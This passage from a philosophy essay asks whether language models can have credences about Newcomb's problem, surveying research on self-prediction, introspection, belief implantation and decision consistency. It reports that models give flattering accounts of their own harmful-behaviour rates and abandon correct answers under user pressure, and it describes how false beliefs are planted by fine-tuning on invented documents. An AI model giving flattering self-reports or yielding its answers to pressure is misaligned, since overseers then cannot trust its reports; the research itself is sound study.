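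They are unsure which is closest to the truth, but one of their experiments bears on whether the Assistant's attitudes affect only what the Assistant itself says. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a simple probability problem, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it was based on usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

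So further training had changed what the network predicted even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. This counts against a strict separation between the character's attitudes and the network's forecasts. But the change resembles wishful thinking more than a belief, since nothing about the tasks was evidence of how the coin would land. If a preference for one-boxing affected a model's forecasts in the same way, the model might overestimate how often other authors agree with it. That would show that the Assistant's preference had spread to the forecasts, but it would also make the model a worse judge of the debate.

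The conversation and the Assistant are more plausible believers than the network as a whole. A credence should respond to arguments and affect what its holder later concludes. A conclusion about the boxes reached in a conversation can affect the reasoning ten pages later, and a stable Assistant might reach the same conclusion in thousands of conversations. But the network also writes as Lewis and as his opponents, so crediting it with the Assistant's view would require a reason to treat what it writes as the Assistant differently from what it writes as anyone else.

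### Models' reports about themselves

Even if a chatbot had a view about the boxes, asking might not reveal it, because recent experiments suggest that models' descriptions of themselves are often about chatbots in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did various things, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user disagreed, and asked the models to predict these rates. They tested twelve versions of models from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and calculated how well each model's predictions correlated with its actual behaviour across situations. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the predictions were useless.

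| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |

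The models differed from one another, so each had distinctive behaviour to predict. On some tests, nearly all the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, a record of each model's past behaviour, it predicted better than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19).

When asked what they would do, the models tended to answer with a policy, such as "I would not", and predict a rate of exactly zero. When asked what a typical AI assistant would do, they tended to estimate a frequency. In one comparison that changed only who the final question was about, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. But changing who the question was about didn't make the answers more informative about the particular model. Whatever wording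 Blandfort and Pawar used, a committee of the other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did, as long as the models could see the test items.

"I would not" sounds like a decision, and in Moran's terms it might be an answer to a deliberative question. A person who says "I would never give in to pressure" may be committing herself to a standard rather than predicting her own behaviour. This could explain why such statements are poor forecasts. But a commitment should make some difference to what one does, and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, then abandoned correct answers at rates that varied with the subject. Blandfort and Pawar think the models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and present it in a flattering way when they describe themselves. From a description, models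 predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The tests were about conduct, so they don't directly show how well models report opinions. They do suggest caution in interpreting answers about Newcomb's problem. If a chatbot answers "I would take one box" and then estimates that 60% of AI assistants would do so, the first answer may state a policy and the second a frequency, so we can't recover a credence by comparing them.

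Other researchers have found evidence that models know some things about themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model therefore seemed to be using information that the records did not contain. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a competing explanation, which is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. The researchers who proposed this found no further advantage when a model predicted itself.

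Singh and colleagues note that Binder's result also fits a model that simulates its own response. A model could forecast its next essay well this way, by in effect starting the essay internally and basing the forecast on the direction it takes. But this would still be a forecast, and the essay might still imitate other authors.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting what the records covered, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model was now partly describing how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for why their results are more negative than Binder's. When a model answers a single prompt, its internal activity represents features of that answer, and training might teach the model to report them. But that activity doesn't represent how often the model does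 something across many different situations. If this is right, a chatbot might be able to tell which way its current essay is heading but not how often it defends one-boxing in other conversations.

Lindsey tested self-knowledge more directly, by adding a pattern that represents a concept to the internal activity of Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything, which they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues wondered whether models were detecting the tampering itself or just that something was unusual. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards the concept, and four openly available models often reported these as tampering too. They could not run this test on the Claude models, because the one Lindsey used isn't available outside Anthropic. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), another follow-up to Lindsey's work, argues that models can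 detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the concept. A model with only that ability could not tell us which decision theory it favoured.

One experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined was meant to test whether models can introspect on their beliefs. Researchers had given models false information that conflicted with what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each model's internal activity favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. But a simple classifier did at least as well using only representations of words such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them in context. On one set of questions for Gemma 3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. So the models could have succeeded by guessing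 from the question.

A similar problem affects models' reports of their own temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that seemed able to identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But it generally reported a low temperature when the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence, and a different model that read the same prompt and sentence did just as well. The first model could therefore have got its answer by reading its own text, whereas a person can know that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour.

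Some results are more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code and that could state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe its code. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, which they should not be able to infer from general knowledge of chatbots, and offers causal evidence of how such self-knowledge arises inside them. The October 2026 survey nonetheless calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) explains that accurate reports alone often can't establish introspection, so researchers also need evidence of the internal process that produces them.

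Most of these experiments test whether a model can observe its internal states or predict its habits. Evans's method, which answers "Do I believe it?" by considering whether it is true, requires neither. Singh and colleagues say their criticism is aimed at claims of inner inspection, which they distinguish from this transparent procedure. A chatbot asked whether it believes that one-boxing is rational could consider the predictor and the money and reach a conclusion. Its answer could then express a credence even if it was very bad at predicting what it would say in its next conversation.

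## What would turn a forecast into a credence

People can know the debate about Newcomb's problem very well and have no view of their own about which choice is rational. A pollster might know that 56% of philosophers who take a side favour two boxes. An actor might have played a one-boxer so often that he can improvise new speeches in the part. A debate coach might prepare students for either side and know which arguments tend to win over judges. A language model that predicts philosophical writing well has something like all three skills. What more does it take to have a credence that one-boxing is rational?

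### What theories of credence require

The answer depends partly on what a credence is. One tradition ties credence to choice. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought in the 1920s that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Offer Sally a bet that pays $1 if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. If *U* measures how much she values each prospect, her credence in the claim is

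*P* = (*U*(bet) − *U*($0)) / (*U*($1) − *U*($0))

So if the bet's value to her is two thirds of the way from the value of getting nothing to the value of getting a dollar, her credence is 2/3. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough chooses as if maximising expected value according to some set of probabilities. Bryan Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, explains that we can call those probabilities her beliefs.

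The pollster's willingness to bet at 56 to 44 that the next philosopher who takes a side will be a two-boxer reveals her credence in a claim about a philosopher. To have a credence about rationality on this approach, she would need preferences among options whose value to her depends on which choice is rational. A pretrained model may not have preferences at all. One could treat lowering its training penalty as its preference, but that penalty depends only on which words come next, so Savage's method would recover probabilities of texts.

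Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to this approach with the example of a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest. The monk is indifferent among all things, so no bet would reveal his confidence. Elliott accepts that the monk refutes any theory on which credences are nothing more than a person's current preferences, but doubts that many people have held such a theory. Elliott still considers the link with preference one of the most central features of credence, with a special role in explaining why we can measure credence with numbers. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, also treats betting as only a moderately good guide to credence, since someone who refuses for religious reasons to bet may have a high credence that gamblers go to hell.

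Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. They can say that the monk's confidence is the kind of state that guides choice in people who want something. For them, a credence in one-boxing would be a state that arguments about the boxes tend to strengthen or weaken, and that inclines a person who wants to choose rationally to take only one box. The pollster's forecast has different causes and effects, since it comes from questionnaires and leads to predictions about philosophers.

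Interpretationists ask which beliefs would best make sense of what someone does. On Daniel Dennett's version, as Wilder explains it, something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a fairly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. The standard of rationality matters because strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. If a model only continues texts, we can treat it as an agent that aims to predict authors and believes that 56% of them are two-boxers. Adding a credence about which choice is rational wouldn't improve our predictions of what it writes. An interpretationist would therefore look for behaviour that beliefs about authors explain badly.

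*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) favours looking inside the model, since researchers have limited evidence from its behaviour but complete access to its internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation of truth, which would let the model tag a claim as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and use the tag in producing text. The tags should be accurate on settled questions, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use them the way one uses beliefs. If a model's tag on "one-boxing is rational" only recorded how many philosophers agree, it would not be a credence in one-boxing.

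Eriksson and Hájek take credence to be primitive, meaning that it can't be defined in terms of preferences or anything else. On their view, a person's bets and conclusions are evidence of her credences but don't constitute them. If they are right, nothing we added to a forecaster could guarantee that it had acquired a credence, though some additions could make this much more likely.

### A standard of truth

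The pollster's forecast is already true or false, depending on how philosophers divide. But a credence in one-boxing should be more accurate the closer it is to 1 if one-boxing is rational, and the closer it is to 0 if it isn't.

A developer might try to give a model this standard by rewarding truthful answers to questions that raters can check. Even if the training succeeds completely on those questions, the model may have learned either to say what is true or to say what well-informed raters accept. Both policies earn the same reward throughout training, but they could give different answers to Newcomb's problem.

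Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same difficulty in testing for beliefs. Researchers have to use settled claims, which excludes "humans have free will" and much of the rest of philosophy. But among settled claims, the true ones are usually also the ones scientists accept, or the ones that are both true and believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect truth in claims such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated claims, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that accompanied truth only in sentences without "not".

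Expert opinion is sometimes wrong on questions we can check. Mathematicians have sometimes believed a conjecture for decades before someone found a counterexample. A developer could train a model only on text written before the discovery, then reward it for rejecting the conjecture that experts still accepted. If the model then corrected experts in other fields, it would probably have learned to aim at truth. We still couldn't check that this aim extended to rational choice, but we can't check that for people either. Children learn what "true" means from simple cases, and some later apply it to Newcomb's problem. So rewarding truthful answers could teach a model to aim at truth even on a question that raters can't check, although we could never tell from the rewards that it had.

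A developer could also reward a model for judging arguments well instead of for reaching the right verdict. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts that each defend a position on a subject such as decision theory or AI risk. Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and the researchers tested how closely models matched the ratings. This partly avoids the need to know which positions are correct. The experts agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, so the ratings seem to reflect more than one person's taste. But Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model rewarded for matching these ratings could do well by forecasting what Cooper would think of each argument.

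A credence probably requires a standard of truth, since nobody has an opinion about one-boxing if nothing could make that opinion mistaken. (Expressivists can agree, but would explain such mistakes in terms of norms.) The standard is not sufficient, because a student who ticks "one box" at random in an exam gives an answer that may be incorrect without becoming any more confident in one-boxing.

### Response to arguments

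The debate coach changes her advice and her forecast of who will win when a student brings her a strong new objection to two-boxing. To distinguish her from someone with a credence, we can show them both an argument that persuades nearly every judge but contains a subtle mistake, and then point out the mistake to them in private. Someone whose confidence had risen because of the argument should return to their earlier credence. The coach can keep using the argument and only needs to prepare a reply in case an opponent notices the mistake.

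One could test a model in the same way, by asking it both how unsuspecting readers will react and which choice of boxes is rational. If the mistake changes only the second answer, that answer isn't a forecast of those readers' reactions, though it could still be a forecast of what a more careful reader would say.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well models' apparent beliefs withstand arguments. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In one condition they stated the claim in the model's instructions, and in another they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents from a world in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Across 24 claims, both methods usually led the model to use the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart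 oven, although the model resisted some blatantly false claims.

A second model then argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The instructed model often gave the claim up, much as an actor might drop his character's opinions when seriously challenged. The fine-tuned model usually kept the claim and often argued back. It more readily gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

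Slocum and colleagues treat this resistance as a sign of deep belief, but it is an ambiguous sign of a credence. The challenger was right, so a thinker who stayed equally confident through four rounds of good objections might be failing to respond to reasons. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens, but its answers hardly changed, and it rarely reversed a view it had reached early in its reasoning. But 40,000 documents are a lot of apparent evidence, and it may be reasonable to trust them over one sceptic in a conversation.

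These claims were all factual, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not study normative beliefs. A similar study of Newcomb's problem could use two sets of invented documents. One would report that nearly all philosophers had become one-boxers, without saying why. The other would describe a powerful new argument for one-boxing that had not yet changed anyone's mind. A forecast of what authors believe should change mainly in response to the reports, while a credence should change in response to the argument.

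A credence need not respond to arguments. Someone who is completely certain that two-boxing is right has a credence of 1, and updating by Bayes' theorem will never lower it. Still, it would be odd to call a state a credence about the boxes if no consideration about them could have affected it or any similar state in other thinkers. Responding to arguments is also not sufficient for having a credence, because one can respond to how persuasive they are, as the coach does.

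### Guidance of choice

Williamson describes a cautious woman called Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. When she decides what to do, she relies on the premise that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing. She doesn't rely on the premise that it will lose, which would support throwing it away. Williamson uses the case to distinguish a high credence from outright belief, but it can also be used to ask which premises a forecaster relies on. The pollster relies on "56% of these philosophers favour two boxes" when she sells her forecast. If she had to choose between the boxes herself, that premise alone wouldn't settle how many to take.

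Stakes provide a more exact test. Suppose someone trusts the predictor almost completely and has a credence of 0.1 in the theories that recommend one-boxing and 0.9 in those that recommend two-boxing. If one-boxing theories are right, taking one box is better by the difference between the two prizes. If two-boxing theories are right, taking both is better by the smaller prize. She could decide by weighting each advantage by her credence in the corresponding theories.

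| Prizes | Weighted advantage of one box | Weighted advantage of two boxes | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 and $1,000 | 0.1 × $999,000 = $99,900 | 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 | One box |
| $2,000 and $1,000 | 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 | 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 | Two boxes |

More generally, let *c* be her credence in one-boxing and *R* the ratio of the large prize to the small one. She takes one box if *c*(*R* − 1) is greater than 1 − *c*, which simplifies to *R* > 1/*c*. With a credence of 0.1, she switches at a ratio of 10 to 1. If we didn't know her credence, we could work it out from the ratio at which she switched.

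A forecaster's answers depend on what authors write at each ratio. If authors ignore the stakes, the forecast of two-boxing stays at 56% when the ratio falls from 1000 to 2. If some authors hedge, the forecast changes gradually as the ratio passes each author's switching point, whereas a single thinker should switch once. But a single switch may not show that a fine-tuned model has a credence of its own. If its training taught it to give the most likely answer, it would also switch once, at the ratio where the majority answer among authors changes.

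The test also works only for people who hedge in this way, and philosophers disagree about whether people should. Someone who did so and still took both boxes at the usual ratio of 1000 to 1 would need a credence in one-boxing below 0.001. Many two-boxers are probably less certain than that, and either reject this way of choosing or were just reporting in the survey which theory they think is right. So a thinker who never switches may still have a middling credence.

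*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal version of this test on seven models from early 2026. All seven chose one box in the standard problem. The author then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when asked again, and the other four stayed with one box.

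With a prize of $1,001, evidential theory recommends two boxes unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate, so switching to two boxes doesn't show that these two models were less sure of one-boxing theories. DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99%, which makes one-boxing worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so a convinced evidential theorist would have switched too. Grok 4 got nearly the same figures but still chose one box. Prizes of $2,000 and $1,000 would make a better test, because evidential theory then recommends one box as long as the predictor is more than 75% accurate, and so could not explain a switch to two boxes with a predictor that was right 99% of the time.

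Other experiments test whether models' choices fit their apparent beliefs. Wilder describes research with Khurram Yamin on simple decisions that depend on an unknown fact. If a model's belief sums up everything it knows about that fact, learning the fact shouldn't help us predict the model's choice once we know the belief. For example, if a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, its choice of treatment shouldn't depend on whether the patient has it. Strong models came fairly close to meeting this condition, which suggests that their beliefs about such facts guide their choices. We can't run the same test on Newcomb's problem, because we would need to know which choice is rational.

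Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ask whether models merely imitate reasons for their choices or choose according to some systematic structure. They have models choose between two options that differ on several graded attributes, then check whether the attribute a model reports as most important is the one that matters in its decisions. One could similarly test whether a model that cites the predictor's accuracy to justify its choice changes that choice when the accuracy changes.

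The Zen monk suggests that a credence need not actually guide choice, though functionalists will still want it to be a state that would guide him if he wanted anything. A number can also affect someone's choices without being his credence. The actor could play a cautious gambler who gives one-boxing a probability of 0.1, and correctly switch at 10 to 1 on stage, but the credence would be the gambler's. To show that it was the actor's, we would have to see how he chose when he wasn't playing that part.

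### Stability across prompts and characters

A model's answers should be more stable if they express a credence than if they come from whichever character the prompt suggests. An actor can defend one-boxing in one play and two-boxing in the next without having changed his mind.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a large set of questions that can help to test this. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the set contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as which choice the model recommends. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of an attitude question, in which the model has to say whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies. Causal decision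 theory recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because the copy will probably do the same.

Current models are very good at the questions with correct answers. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. This shows that it can work out what the theories imply, which a good debate coach can also do.

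The attitude questions bear more directly on stability, and the findings are lopsided. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to one-box. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 leading models on 64 Newcomb-like problems with different themes and payoffs. Across 5,760 responses, the models supported evidential theory 84% of the time on average.

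Only about 44% of philosophers who take a side favour one box, so these models aren't simply reproducing philosophers' opinions. But they might be forecasting other people's. The LessWrong post suggests that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online, or that human raters may prefer one-boxing answers. It also mentions a review of surveys, led by Oesterheld, in which the larger surveys were almost evenly split but slightly favoured one-boxing. Fine-tuning that rewards the single best answer could turn a slight edge into near-unanimity. The post's author also considers that the models may one-box because one-boxing is right.

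The models' attitudes don't fully match evidential theory, either. The same post asked about a world in which a genetic lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading, evidential theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence that one has the lesion. All the models that answered chose to smoke, and all but Kimi were very confident. The author notes that one-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have run. But philosophers often present the smoking case as an objection to evidential theory, so a model could have learned each answer from what people usually write about that problem.

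Stated probabilities are also less stable than these averages might suggest. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model for the probabilities of related claims. If one copy gives a claim a probability of 0.4, another copy shouldn't give a probability of 0.5 that this claim and a second one are both true. The best models in August 2026 were still well short of full consistency on 567 such constraints, which the researchers had checked by hand. People aren't fully consistent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree.

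Attitudes that a model acquires in training can persist, at least partly, when its role changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or capable. The researchers then presented new situations and asked about matters that the training had not covered, such as why something happened or how to cope with it. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, and they recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%.

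During training, the model's instructions had cast it as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues gave it standard assistant instructions, or none, 44% to 88% of the shift remained. The shift also affected unrelated behaviour. Models trained on the belief that they were incapable answered about as many factual questions correctly as those trained on the opposite belief. But when allowed to answer "I don't know", they did so about three to six times as often on questions that both groups could answer correctly.

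These results bear on stability and guidance of choice, and suggest that training on a one-boxer's casual remarks might change how a model chooses in Newcomb-like problems. However, Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. They could also produce most of the same effects on behaviour without training, by describing the belief in the prompt. A role can therefore affect a model's behaviour as widely as a trained belief while the role lasts.

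A credence needs to last only long enough for its holder to draw some conclusion from it. Someone who becomes a one-boxer during a lecture and changes her mind on the way home can still have had a credence in between. But stability is clearly not sufficient, because the pollster may give the same forecast for years.

### Endorsement

Someone who endorses one-boxing accepts it as their own view of what to do and is ready to defend it. The pollster, the actor and the coach can all describe or argue for one-boxing without endorsing it, so endorsement seems to be what they lack.

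A credence of one's own is hard to identify from words, since an actor can say "I would take one box" in every performance without believing it. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5, when asked about the $1,001 prize, examined its own inclinations. It noted that taking both boxes now felt more tempting, called that feeling a mistake, and said that if it switched, "I wasn't really a principled one-boxer". This reads like someone holding herself to a view she endorses, but a good novelist could write the same speech for a character. Claude also said that nothing structural had changed, which is wrong under evidential decision theory unless the predictor is almost perfect.

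Wu and colleagues found some evidence that it matters whether a view is presented as the model's own. They trained models on the same sentences in several formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift towards the trained belief was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. So the models didn't just learn to reproduce the sentences regardless of whose thoughts they were supposed to be.

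More surprisingly, the models kept at least three quarters of the shift when the gloomy thoughts were presented as Sam's. A person who reads hundreds of Sam's gloomy thoughts should learn that Sam feels incapable, but usually won't start to feel incapable herself. Models trained on their own replies also changed their judgements about other people by about as much as their judgements about themselves. In these models, learning what someone else thinks was not cleanly separate from coming to respond as that person would. If the same is true of larger models and of philosophy, training on many one-boxers' essays might make a model more inclined to one-box, even if every essay carried its author's name. The model would then have more than a forecast, but it would have acquired the inclination from exposure, without weighing any arguments.

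Requiring endorsement is too demanding if endorsement involves thinking about one's own opinions, since young children presumably have credences before they can do this. The requirement is much more plausible if endorsing a claim only means relying on it in one's own reasoning, but then it adds little to the requirement that a credence guide choice.

Treating endorsement as sufficient raises a similar problem. Saying "I believe it" is not enough, because the actor can say it without believing it. Sincerely accepting that one-boxing is probably rational would be enough, but only because anyone who does so already has a fairly high credence that it is. We would still need a way to tell sincere acceptance from a performance.

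### Testing the additions together

None of these additions is enough, partly because a forecaster can have each one without the others. The coach responds to arguments, and the actor can make choices that fit a credence. A better test would check whether a single state does several of these things at once.

Responding to arguments and guiding choice are the most useful pair to combine. The earlier thinker with a credence of 0.1 in one-boxing switches from two boxes to one when the prize ratio reaches 10:1. If she learns of an argument that was ten times as likely to survive scrutiny if one-boxing is rational as if it isn't, her odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9. Her credence is then about 0.53, and she should switch at a ratio of about 1.9:1. A survey of philosophers need not change her credence or the ratio at which she switches.

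Researchers could look for the same pattern in a model by asking for its credence, finding the ratio at which it switches, and repeating both measurements after giving it either an argument or a survey. They would also need to vary the wording and the character, and to use a predictor accurate enough that evidential theory recommends one box at every ratio tested. If the model's stated credence and its choices moved together in response to the argument, and neither changed in response to the survey, a forecast of how philosophers divide would be a poor explanation of the results. None of the experiments above combines these measurements.

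A model could still pass by accurately imitating one imaginary thinker, but this matters less the more the model does as that thinker. Suppose an actor playing a one-boxer never left the role, made all his own decisions in it and revised the character's opinions when he heard good arguments. He would be very hard to distinguish from a real one-boxer. A functionalist would say he had become one, while someone who takes credence to be primitive could still wonder whether he had.
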